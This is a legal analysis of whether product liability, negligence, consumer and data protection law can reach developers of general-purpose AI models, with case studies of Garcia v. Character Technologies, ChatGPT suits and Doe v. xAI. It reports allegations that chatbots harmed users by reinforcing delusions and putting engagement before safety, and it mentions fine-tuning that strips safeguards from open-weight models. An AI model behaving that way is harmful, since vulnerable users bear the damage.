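# Whether Existing General Laws Can Reach the Developers of General-Purpose AI Models

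## Who makes, adapts and runs a general-purpose model, and whom each law addresses

A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, such as answering questions, drafting documents or writing software, and companies build it into many different products. Its developer is the company that trains it and then releases it or sells access to it. When a product that relies on the model injures or misleads someone, the business that sold or operated the product is the obvious defendant, but the developer's legal position is much less clear.

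*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. But most of the law that might apply to a developer is older general law, which was not written for AI and applies across the economy, to carmakers and banks as much as to software companies. The most relevant areas here are product liability, consumer protection, data protection and administrative law. Each applies to particular roles, such as manufacturer or public body, and the companies behind an AI product do not fit those roles neatly.

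### From the developer to the person harmed

*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, uses a hiring service as an example. A developer trains a general-purpose model. A recruitment-software company fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, on data from its own clients and builds an online service around the result. Employers and recruitment agencies buy the service and use it when deciding whom to hire. A job applicant, who had no say in any of this, may lose a position because of an error introduced at any stage. The software company is the integrator, a company that builds a product on another company's model. The employer is the deployer, the business or public body that puts the finished product to use.

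Harvey and Thomson Reuters are integrators of this kind. Both fine-tune OpenAI's models on their own legal data and sell the resulting assistants to lawyers, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026). The developer supplies the model and the computing infrastructure for fine-tuning, while the integrator brings the data and legal expertise. Both the developer and the integrator may therefore have contributed to a later fault in the assistant.

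No single company in the chain is likely to understand all of it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study that Microsoft helped to fund, compares what each party knows. Developers know their models' limitations and common failures but not how others will use them. Integrators adapt the model for the setting where harm happens, but they are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. Deployers understand their own use best but may not know of weaknesses found further up the chain. A company may also keep a known risk quiet for commercial reasons, or may not realise that it has created one, and some risks appear only when one company's part is combined with another's. The study argues that the business using the system should remain primarily responsible, but that regulators should also recognise the role of developers and integrators.

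The AI industry is less orderly than the word "chain" suggests. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026 to map a network of about 9,700 organisations. It defines one organisation as upstream of another if the first supplies inputs that materially enable the second's AI work. The map omits private deals and is densest around the large developers, so it probably misses many small integrators. Many firms are upstream in one relationship and downstream in another. OpenAI, for instance, is a research laboratory, a supplier of models and the operator of a chatbot. This overlap matters legally because the same company can be a supplier of parts in one dispute and the maker of the finished product in another.

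### Three ways a model reaches the public

A developer can offer its own app, sell API access, or publish the model's weights. OpenAI does all three. The choice largely determines what the developer can see, change or switch off once people start using the model.

A developer that offers its own app is also the integrator and deployer. Users of ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, for example, type into a service that the developer designed and runs on its servers. The developer can keep records of the exchanges, within the limits of privacy law and its own promises to users. It can change the model, the instructions that steer it, the filters around it and the warnings on the screen. It can also close an account or withdraw the whole service.

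With access through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program calls on another, the model stays on the developer's servers. Another company, the integrator, builds a product whose software sends the model requests and receives the answers. The developer can still monitor patterns of use, update safety filters, revoke a customer's access or shut the system down, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, points out that a repair to the model reaches every customer at once. The integrator runs the product around the model, which means it designs the screen, decides whether to check users' ages and chooses its customers. A request that looks harmless on the developer's servers may come from a setting where a wrong answer is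 dangerous. But the integrator has no access to the underlying model to correct an error in it, and may also lack the expertise. Brown argues from this that the more control a developer keeps, the more responsibility it should carry.

A developer loses nearly all of that control when it publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters acquired in training, because anyone can then download the model and run it without the developer. The smaller of the two open-weight models that OpenAI published in August 2025 could run on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledged that the company could not add further protections or revoke access if attackers retrained the models for harm. It also warned that some businesses would have to build extra safeguards to match the protections that come with OpenAI's API.

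A developer can publish a corrected version, and a hosting site such as Hugging Face can take down the old one, but nobody has to install the correction, and existing copies remain. Licence terms also give developers little control. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for military purposes that Meta's licence expressly prohibited. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that such models often pass through several parties in different countries. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that the platforms that distribute a model and the businesses that deploy it are then left to check customers and monitor use.

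An open-weight developer's real control comes before release, when it chooses training data, tests the model and prepares the published documentation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which removing harmful material from the training data worked ten times better against malicious fine-tuning than defences added after training. A claimant seeking to hold the developer responsible would probably have to find fault with decisions it made before release.

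### Whom the four bodies of law address

Product liability law lets people claim compensation from the manufacturers of unsafe products, and usually also from the makers of their components. The claimant must show that a defect in design, manufacture or warnings made the product unsafe by the legal standard and caused the damage. Many of these laws impose strict liability, which means the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. If a model counts as a product, an integrator looks like the manufacturer of a finished product and a developer like the maker of a component. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to manufacturers of defective components and software. Outside the EU, whether a model counts as a product is more open to argument.

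Consumer protection law forbids traders from misleading the public and often from treating it unfairly, and it usually lets a regulator act without waiting for an injured person to sue. A developer that offers its own app to the public is plainly a trader. A developer that sells only API access deals with other businesses, so consumer law may reach it mainly through rules against helping others to deceive. In the United States, under the doctrine of means and instrumentalities, a company breaks consumer law by supplying others with the means to deceive. Brown quotes a 2023 warning from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, that makers of generative AI should consider foreseeable misuse at the design stage and ask whether the risk is too high to offer the product. The warning was guidance and did not bind courts.

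Data protection law applies to those who handle information about identifiable people. The controller decides why and how personal data are used and has most of the duties. The processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and has fewer. A developer can be both, a controller for the personal data it trains a model on and a processor for the data that API customers send it. The contract does not settle which role a developer has. Brown points out that Microsoft, Google and Amazon commonly ask customers for permission to use their data to improve the companies' own AI services, and that a supplier that does this may in reality be a controller or share that role with its customer.

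Administrative law requires public bodies to stay within their legal powers, follow a fair procedure and have a rational basis for their decisions. Someone who objects to a decision can ask for judicial review, and the court can set the decision aside if the body acted unlawfully. A private developer does not become a public body because a government agency uses its model, so administrative law ordinarily affects the developer only through the agency. Brown notes that public bodies often need information from further up the supply chain to meet their own legal responsibilities, so the agency may need the developer's help.

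Negligence applies alongside these four bodies of law. A person is liable if they owe someone a duty of care, fall below the required standard and so cause foreseeable harm, as the law firm Burges Salmon explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*. Negligence has no fixed list of defendants, so a claimant can try to sue a developer, an integrator or a deployer.

### What an AI-specific law does differently

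The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses developers directly. It calls them "providers" of general-purpose models, while integrators are usually "providers" of AI systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains the division of duties by noting that developers generally have more technical expertise and money, while integrators and deployers are better placed to understand the setting in which people will use the system.

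According to Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), Article 53 requires developers to document how they built and tested a model and to give integrators the information they need for their own compliance. Article 55 requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, and training that uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations triggers these heavier duties. Developers that publish their weights can qualify for lighter documentation duties, on the reasoning that they have given up control over later use. An integrator that fine-tunes a model may become the provider of a new one, but Teichmann treats the threshold for this as one of the Act's serious grey areas. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), a deployer that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose likewise takes on the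 legal position of a provider under Article 25.

These duties apply whether or not anyone has been hurt. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's briefing on the expert report of the same name, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the European Commission's enforcement powers. The Act does not, however, specify whom an injured person can sue. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports the taskforce's observation that the Act regulates extensively but does not address private-law liability. A person who wants compensation from a developer therefore still has to find a general law that provides it.

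### Three questions for every case

A general law reaches a developer if the law's definition covers the developer, the claimant or regulator can trace the harm to the developer, and the court or regulator can act against the developer.

Whether a developer meets a law's definitions can depend on how it releases its model and on the country. A developer may be a trader towards users of its own app but have no dealings with users of an integrator's app. Its model may count as a product in one legal system and a service in another. If a developer falls outside a law's definitions, that law does not apply to it, even if it clearly contributed to the harm.

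Tracing the harm depends partly on evidence of which model produced the output, and whether the fault lay in the model, the fine-tuning or the integrator's instructions. A developer that provides its model through an API may hold records that help. With open weights there may be no record, although the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes techniques for inferring which original model a modified one came from, and for marking weights so that copies remain recognisable.

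Even with good evidence, the developer can argue that it could not have foreseen the use. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* describes a general legal aversion to holding the makers of general-purpose systems with substantial lawful uses liable for what happens downstream. Curl and Rozenshtein see merit in this when hundreds of applications contain the same open model and one of them fails. They also point out that a security flaw in a model can pass into the applications that rely on it, which is a reason to hold the developer responsible. In a non-binding statement on English law in July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, took the view that developers of general-purpose models are unlikely, in most circumstances, to be liable for harm from unforeseeable uses, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026) reports. A&O Shearman's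 *AI liability* reports that the taskforce also thought anyone in the supply chain who had issued software updates to address risks might be more likely to owe a duty of care. If courts accept both points, a developer that keeps its model behind an API and repairs it diligently could carry more legal responsibility than one that publishes the weights and does nothing further.

A law that covers a developer may still be hard to enforce. Brown notes that in Britain the deployer will probably be a local business, while the developer may be outside the reach of British regulators. A developer can obey an order to change or suspend an app or an API but cannot recall weights that others have already copied. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that liability neither fully compensates victims nor deters well when the defendant cannot pay, and a small laboratory that gives its model away may have very little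 money.

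## Garcia v. Character Technologies: Google sued as the maker of a component

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with her lawsuit against Google over a chatbot app that another company had built and run. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, at age 14. He had used the app, Character.AI, for about ten months, mostly to talk with chatbots that imitated characters from the television series Game of Thrones, and Garcia alleged that it caused his death. In October 2024 she sued Character Technologies, the start-up behind the app, and its two founders. She also sued Google, arguing that it had supplied the app's underlying technology.

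The companies' shared history made that argument possible. *Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, recounts that history as Garcia alleged it. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model built for open-ended conversation. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November, founded Character Technologies and launched their chatbot about a year later. In May 2023 the start-up began using Google's cloud computing service, and Google received a convertible note, a debt that can be converted into shares. In August 2024 Google took a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders.

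Character Technologies had its own model, so it was the developer, integrator and deployer. Google's position depended on whether the start-up's model had come from Google, which was disputed.

### What the judge had to decide

Judge Anne Conway was ruling on the defendants' motions to dismiss. At that stage, the judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true, draws reasonable inferences in the claimant's favour, and considers whether they plausibly add up to a breach of the law. If they do, the claimant can demand documents and testimony from the other side, and the defendants can contest every fact, first by asking for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) and then at trial. So when Conway held that Garcia had "sufficiently" alleged that Google was liable, she meant that Google could be liable if Garcia proved her allegations. She did not find that Google had supplied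 anything to the app.

### Why the app counted as a product

Strict product liability in Florida requires a product, and the defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. Florida follows section 402A of the Second Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, which gives a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products but does not define the term. The later Third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property. It adds that other things, such as electricity, can qualify when their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property.

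American courts have generally refused to treat ideas as products. When families blamed deaths on video games, films or the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, judges held that the cassette or the book might be a product but the ideas in it were not. Courts have split over social media. A California state court considered Facebook more like a service than a product, while a federal court in the same state allowed product liability claims about particular features of social media platforms. Conway found the most useful precedent in a Florida trial court's 2022 decision on the ride-hailing company Lyft. A person struck by a Lyft driver argued that the app had distracted the driver. The court treated the app as a product because the complaint concerned how the app worked rather than any idea it expressed.

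Conway divided Garcia's complaints along the same line. Some were about content, such as the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide, and others were about design. Garcia alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages or let them report problems or exclude indecent content, and that its programmers had given the chatbots human mannerisms. Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app and not from the ideas or expressions within it. She accepted that the conversations may have ultimately harmed Setzer, but reasoned that they were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

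That last step is generous to claimants. A lawyer can connect almost any harmful chatbot answer to some design choice, so careful drafting could turn most complaints about content into complaints about design, and an appeals court might not accept this so readily. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, an article written for AI companies, describes the product question as still open after the ruling. John McGinnis, a Northwestern University law professor quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), objects to strict liability for AI altogether. He argues that it compensates visible harm while discouraging systems whose larger benefits are harder to see.

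The line between design and ideas also works differently for a company that supplies only a model. Age checks and reporting buttons belong to the app. The model contributes mostly text, so a claimant must identify a design feature in the way the model produces that text. Garcia pointed to its human-like manner.

### The free-speech defence

Every defendant argued that the First Amendment, the US Constitution's protection of speech, barred all of Garcia's claims. If they were right, the First Amendment would protect the maker of a component as fully as the maker of the app.

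Conway agreed that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech. She compared the company to the beer seller whom the Supreme Court let challenge an Oklahoma law on behalf of young male customers. But the company still had to show that its chatbots' output was speech, and she thought it had done little more than compare the chatbots with video game characters and social media. Courts had protected those for conveying ideas or making expressive choices, so in her view the company had to explain how a chatbot was similar.

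Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in Moody v. NetChoice, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett suggested that a platform expresses itself when it writes an algorithm to remove posts taking a particular position. She doubted whether the same holds when the owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave a language model to decide what that means. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second situation, and said she was "not prepared" to hold that it was speech at this stage.

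Both sides have overstated what Judge Conway decided about whether chatbot output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, Tech Justice Law, which represents Setzer's parents, presents her as concluding that chatbot output lacks the human intent that speech requires. She did not reach that conclusion and left the question for later. The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls her analysis cursory. Commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, argues that chatbot output is protected speech and that a final ruling to the contrary, which Conway did not make, would deter the development of generative AI if other courts followed it.

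### Google as a component maker

Under the component-part doctrine, a company that sells a sound part to a manufacturer is ordinarily not liable when the finished product injures someone. Conway took Florida's version of the doctrine from Scheman-Gonzalez v. Saber Manufacturing, a 2002 state appeals court decision that draws on the Third Restatement. Under that version, a part maker is liable if the part itself was defective and caused the harm. The maker of a sound part is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

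Either way, Google must have supplied a component. Garcia alleged that the model underlying Character.AI was "invented and initially built at Google". Conway noted that this might mean only that the start-up used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public. If so, she held, Google had not supplied a component. She cited a case in which a court refused to treat drug companies as component suppliers merely because generic manufacturers had chosen to use identical labelling. Without such a limit, anyone who published a widely copied AI technique could become a component maker for the whole industry. But Garcia also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design and development, and Conway accepted that as enough.

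Published weights don't fit neatly into either situation. A company that downloads an open-weight model gets the working part, not just a description of how to make one, but the developer may never have dealt with that company. Conway had no reason to consider this. An open-weight developer would presumably compare itself to the drug companies, and a claimant would reply that the model is physically running inside the product.

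To argue that Google had substantially participated, Garcia relied on the cloud agreement. She alleged that Google's specialised processors powered the start-up's model and that without them Character.AI "wouldn't be a product". Conway thought this considerable involvement supported the claim that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. She contrasted it with a 2006 case in which a manufacturer had designed car seats together with the carmaker Saturn. That collaboration was not substantial participation, since most components are designed to work inside a finished product.

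This is the least convincing part of the ruling, because the alleged defect lay in the model, while Google allegedly participated mainly by providing machines to run it. A judge may draw that inference in a claimant's favour on a motion to dismiss, but at trial Garcia would probably have needed evidence that Google's staff helped build a Google model into the app.

For the remaining elements, a defective product and harm caused by the defect, Garcia again pointed to the model's human-like manner. She alleged that it led her son to read too much meaning into text for which nobody was accountable. Google employees had raised almost the same concern about LaMDA's users before the founders left.

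A developer that sells API access plainly supplies the model, so a claimant would avoid the difficulty that nearly defeated Garcia. But if the developer gives every customer the same access and documentation, substantial participation would be hard to show, and the claimant would have to prove that the model itself was defective. A developer whose engineers help a large customer fine-tune a model and build it into a product would be closer to what Garcia alleged. This claim becomes easier the more closely a developer works with an integrator, even if they are working to make the product safer.

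### Aiding and abetting, and Google's reply

Garcia also claimed that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing. For this claim, she had to allege that the start-up had committed a wrong, that Google actually knew of it, and that Google gave substantial assistance. Carelessly failing to notice a wrong does not count as knowledge, and routine business services do not count as substantial assistance.

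To show knowledge, Garcia alleged that Google's own employees had researched the dangers of its models and that internal reports had revealed LaMDA's defects. Conway held that these allegations, if true, could support an inference that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. On whether Google had assisted the company, she distinguished Twitter v. Taamneh, a 2023 Supreme Court case in which the services were open to anybody. Garcia alleged that Google's services were available only to highly sophisticated customers and that Google had tailored them to the start-up's needs. Google objected that aiding and abetting could not apply to product liability because strict liability does not require knowledge of a defect. Conway replied that a claimant could still prove that the defendant knew.

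This theory is harder to use against an ordinary developer. Google knew about LaMDA in unusual detail because the start-up's founders had built it there, and few developers will have that connection with an integrator. The law professor Goldman, in the commentary *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, stresses how complex the relationship was, with the technology developed inside Google, spun out and then partly brought back.

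Google said publicly that it and Character Technologies were "entirely separate". In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, a spokesperson added that Google did not create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it". The second statement is a much better answer to Garcia's case. Being a separate company is no defence to claims that Google supplied a component or aided another company's wrongdoing, because defendants to such claims are normally separate from the company they supplied or aided. Whether Google had contributed a component was a question of fact that a trial would have had to settle.

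### The other claims

Conway also allowed negligence claims to proceed. Florida law imposes a duty of care on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and is in a position to control it, and she held that the defendants had created such a risk by releasing the app to the public. She did not separately consider what Google had released, although Google had argued that it neither made nor distributed the app. Google had also objected that five of the eight claims against it did not distinguish among the defendants. Conway found the complaint "not a model of clarity" but clear enough.

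Garcia's failure-to-warn claim survived because she alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known its dangers. Her claim that the defendants had broken a Florida statute protecting minors from simulated sexual activity online also survived. Her consumer protection claim survived because she alleged that the human-like design misled her son into thinking the characters were real, though she did not allege that he believed the chatbots posing as therapists were licensed.

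Garcia's claim for unjust enrichment, that the defendants had profited unfairly at her son's expense, survived against Google on a narrow ground. Conway held that access to models trained on users' data was too indirect a benefit, but that access to the data itself, which Garcia also alleged, might be direct enough.

She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, finding that the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law and, in any case, was not directed at Garcia herself. She did not decide the founders' objection that a Florida court had no authority over them, and gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on it.

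### The settlement

FIRE points out that a defendant in federal court cannot automatically appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The parties settled before Conway reached the merits of any claim.

In court filings on 7 January 2026, the parties said they had reached "a mediated settlement in principle", according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026), which lists suits in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health* reports that the agreement in Garcia's case covered Google as well as Character.AI and its two founders. JURIST reports that the court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the terms or reopen it for good cause.

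The settlement left the May 2025 order as the only substantial ruling. Lawyers can cite it in other cases, but other judges don't have to follow it, and nobody has tested its account of the facts. The ruling shows that an American court can accept a component claim against a company that supplied AI technology to an app, but it did not hold the company liable.

Character Technologies' bankruptcy showed why claimants want Google in the case. The start-up filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt and an opening offer of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It intended to keep operating while it looked for a buyer, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). An injured person with a claim against the start-up alone would now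 compete with its other creditors for payment.

### Suits over ChatGPT

Claimants do not need the component-part doctrine when the developer runs the app itself. In Raine v. OpenAI, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide are suing in California over his conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that the system failed to disengage and that OpenAI's efforts to keep users engaged conflicted with its safety measures. OpenAI trained the model, designed the app and operates it, so nobody disputes who supplied the technology. The parents must still show that ChatGPT is a product, that its design was defective and that the defect caused the death. Mondaq noted in early 2026 that the court had not resolved duty, defect or causation.

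Two suits allege that ChatGPT reinforced the delusions of Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a bank acting as executor of Adams's estate sued in a California state court, and that Soelberg's estate joined a federal suit about three weeks later. OpenAI asked for the federal case to be dismissed or paused because of the state proceedings. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 because he found too little overlap between the two cases. His ruling concerned where the claims could proceed and did not address product liability.

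The state suit over Adams's death joined a larger group. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered twelve California cases against OpenAI coordinated and put them on hold until a trial judge took them over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). MLex describes all twelve as wrongful-death suits, but National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) also describes plaintiffs who say ChatGPT harmed their own mental health. The official title, ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, reflects the plaintiffs' claims, not a finding that ChatGPT is a product. No 2026 ruling on that question has come to light, though trial-court orders often go unreported.

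OpenAI is contesting a Florida suit in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Conway found a duty in Garcia's case partly because the complaint repeatedly alleged that the defendants knew the app's risks. A court that accepts her approach could still side with OpenAI if it thinks a shooting is too remote from the risks the company knew about.

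Eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated complaints against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and private plaintiffs filed five more that week, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Many of the states' allegations resemble those Meta settled in August over teenagers' use of social media.

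## Doe v. xAI and Stability AI: harm done through other companies' apps

On 16 March 2026 three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in a federal court in San José, California. They allege that someone used an AI app to create child sexual abuse material depicting them and then shared it online. Another company made the app, but the plaintiffs sued xAI because, they said, the app ran on its model. They did not sue the app's maker or the person who used it. They allege little more than an ordinary supply relationship between xAI and the app's maker, whereas Garcia could point to years of dealings between Google and the start-up behind Character.AI. The teenagers' case therefore tests more directly whether American law can hold a developer liable for harm done through another company's product.

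In July 2026 the teenagers' lawyers amended the complaint. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that they added a second defendant, Stability AI, which develops the Stable Diffusion image models, and two plaintiffs who allege the same kind of harm through Grok itself. xAI was the developer, integrator and deployer for the two new plaintiffs, so only the teenagers' claims involve an outside app. xAI merged with Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX earlier in the year and took the name SpaceXAI in July.

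### An app that allegedly sent requests to xAI

The March pleading, *Class Action Complaint* (2026), rests on API access. It alleges that xAI licenses its image and video models to outside companies, often abroad, which sell subscriptions to their own apps and use Grok to generate the output. The plaintiffs' lawyers reasoned that a company has a strong commercial motive to keep a proprietary model on its own servers, because anyone with a copy could spread it. They therefore alleged that xAI's machines produced the material, stored it and sent it back through the app.

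Much of this was inference. The lawyers pleaded the licensing "on information and belief", which in American pleadings means they thought it was true but could not yet prove it. They cited as evidence xAI's announcement of an image and video API on 28 January 2026. But one of the teenagers, Jane Doe 1, had learned of the material more than seven weeks earlier, on 6 December 2025. The announcement does not show that xAI licensed a model before January, though it may well have done so.

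### An app allegedly built on Stability AI's weights

The amended complaint instead alleges that the app "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools", according to Michigan Public. The plaintiffs' law firm, Lieff Cabraser, describes two proposed nationwide classes, one of people harmed through Grok and one of people harmed through apps built on Stability AI's models. The theory that an outside app sent requests to xAI may therefore no longer matter to any named plaintiff's claims, but it still shows how a victim might sue a developer that offers its model through an API.

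The change also shows how hard it is to trace harm to a model. A victim may see only the output, and even the app's users may not know whose model the app uses. The app's maker knows, but is not a party to the case.

Stability AI's models are open-weight, so requests to the app may never have reached the company. The plaintiffs therefore criticise what the company did before release, alleging that it trained early versions on a dataset it knew contained child sexual abuse material. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* cites a 2023 Stanford study that found such material in the dataset, which was built by unguided collection from the web. Stable Diffusion 1.0 came with a classifier meant to block illegal output, but other developers could make modified versions that bypassed it.

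The plaintiffs put more weight on the releases that followed. Stability AI said it had filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2, and some users complained of censorship. The plaintiffs allege that the company then removed the stronger restrictions from its next release to win users back. Michigan Public cites academic research that found a later version produced a higher proportion of sexual content than version 2, which had been much less popular than the models before and after it. The research fits the plaintiffs' account of what changed, but it cannot establish the company's motive. Stability AI told NPR, the public radio network whose report Michigan Public carried, that it had "implemented robust safeguards", and called any suggestion that safety was not a top priority "categorically wrong".

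### Strict liability for the design

To win on strict liability, the plaintiffs must show that the model is a product, that its design was defective when it left the developer, and that the defect caused their harm during an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. California courts let bystanders sue, which matters here because the teenagers never used the app.

The California Supreme Court set out the state's two tests for a defective design in Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978). A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits were greater. This helps a claimant who has no access to the developer's records.

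The plaintiffs list safeguards that they say other developers use, including filtering training data, giving the model standing instructions, rejecting certain requests and checking images before a user sees them. They allege that xAI used none of the industry's standard methods. This is overstated, because they acknowledge that xAI had instructed Grok not to create child sexual abuse material. Their better argument is that the instruction was bound to fail, because a model that can produce sexual images of adults cannot reliably be kept from producing them of children.

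Expert witnesses would dispute that claim. If filters can separate sexual images of adults from those of children, the alleged defect is a missing filter, which is comparatively cheap to fix. If they cannot, the defect is xAI's decision to allow sexual imagery at all, and a jury would have to weigh the value of lawful adult images against the risk to children. xAI could argue that this was a legitimate product choice, and the plaintiffs would answer that most of its large competitors chose otherwise.

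The plaintiffs' March claim also describes the wrong kind of product for an API case. It treats Grok as something the public gets from app stores and uses as xAI intended, but an outside app's maker buys access to a model and builds its own product around it. If the plaintiffs sued xAI as a supplier, the component-part doctrine that Judge Conway applied to Google would matter more, and they would have to identify a defect in the model itself. If the app's maker had retrained Stability AI's model, Stability AI would have another defense, because a manufacturer can argue that a later substantial change, not its own design, made the product dangerous.

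### Negligence and the criminal in between

In a negligence claim, a judge decides whether the developer owed the victim a duty of care. Under California law, people must generally take reasonable care, but they ordinarily have no duty to protect others from a third party's crime. There is an exception if the defendant has a special relationship with the criminal or the victim, and the no-duty rule does not protect a defendant whose own conduct created the danger.

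A developer would therefore say that it merely failed to stop a criminal, while the plaintiffs allege that xAI created the danger by designing, promoting and selling a tool that would produce the material on request. The marketing is relevant to that allegation because xAI advertised a "spicy" mode for sexual content in 2025, and Musk promoted it himself.

Harm is usually foreseeable if that general kind of harm was likely, even if the developer did not predict this particular offender. Besides the marketing, the plaintiffs point to published instructions from November 2025 that told Grok to assume good intent and not to treat words such as "teenage" as proof that someone was under age. They also cite reports to xAI that people were misusing Grok in this way.

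Some of this evidence comes too late for Jane Doe 1. The plaintiffs rely on an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026, of which some 23,000 appeared to depict children. Jane Doe 1 had already learned of the material by then. The estimate could support the claims of people harmed later, or an order requiring stronger safeguards, but it cannot show what xAI should have foreseen in the autumn. The marketing is better evidence for her because it came earlier.

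A company does not always owe a duty of care, even when harm is foreseeable. In Modisette v. Apple (2018), a California appeals court held that Apple owed no such duty to a family whose car was hit by a driver using its video-calling app, FaceTime. Apple had applied for a patent on technology to lock drivers out, and the family argued that Apple should have installed it. The court thought the link between the phone's design and the crash was too remote. It also gave weight to the burden that such a duty would place on phone makers and to the benefits of their products. A developer of a general-purpose model could make a similar argument. The plaintiffs' best reply is that FaceTime only distracted the driver, whereas the model produced the harmful material itself.

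If the developer owes a duty, it can still argue that the user's crime was a superseding cause, meaning a later event so independent that it relieves the earlier wrongdoer of responsibility. But under the Second Restatement of Torts, a crime does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was negligent because it made that kind of crime likely.

The closest American precedents involve guns. In Ileto v. Glock (2003), the federal appeals court that covers California allowed shooting victims to pursue negligence and public nuisance claims against a gun maker. The victims alleged that the company knowingly oversupplied the market in a way that fed illegal sales. In 2005 Congress passed a law protecting gun makers from many such suits, and the same court later held that the law barred the claims against Glock. No statute like this has been written for AI developers, so they must rely on ordinary tort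 defences and whatever protection Section 230, discussed below, gives them.

Stability AI's version of this defence is stronger than xAI's because two parties stand between its model and the victims: the app's maker and the user. If the maker designed the app for abuse, that was a separate deliberate wrong. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of such services in a 2024 state-court case. The *Second Amended Complaint* alleges that their websites exploit open-source image models to make nude images of women and girls without their consent. Suing the operators avoids most of the argument about remoteness, since the alleged harm is their whole business, but closing one site leaves the model available to the next.

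### What each developer could have done

A court judging reasonable care would look at what the developer could have done. With an API, xAI could have blocked illegal requests and images, or cut off the app's maker, as evidence of misuse came in. It might not have known who was using the app, since the outside company holds the customer accounts, but it could have blocked images without that information.

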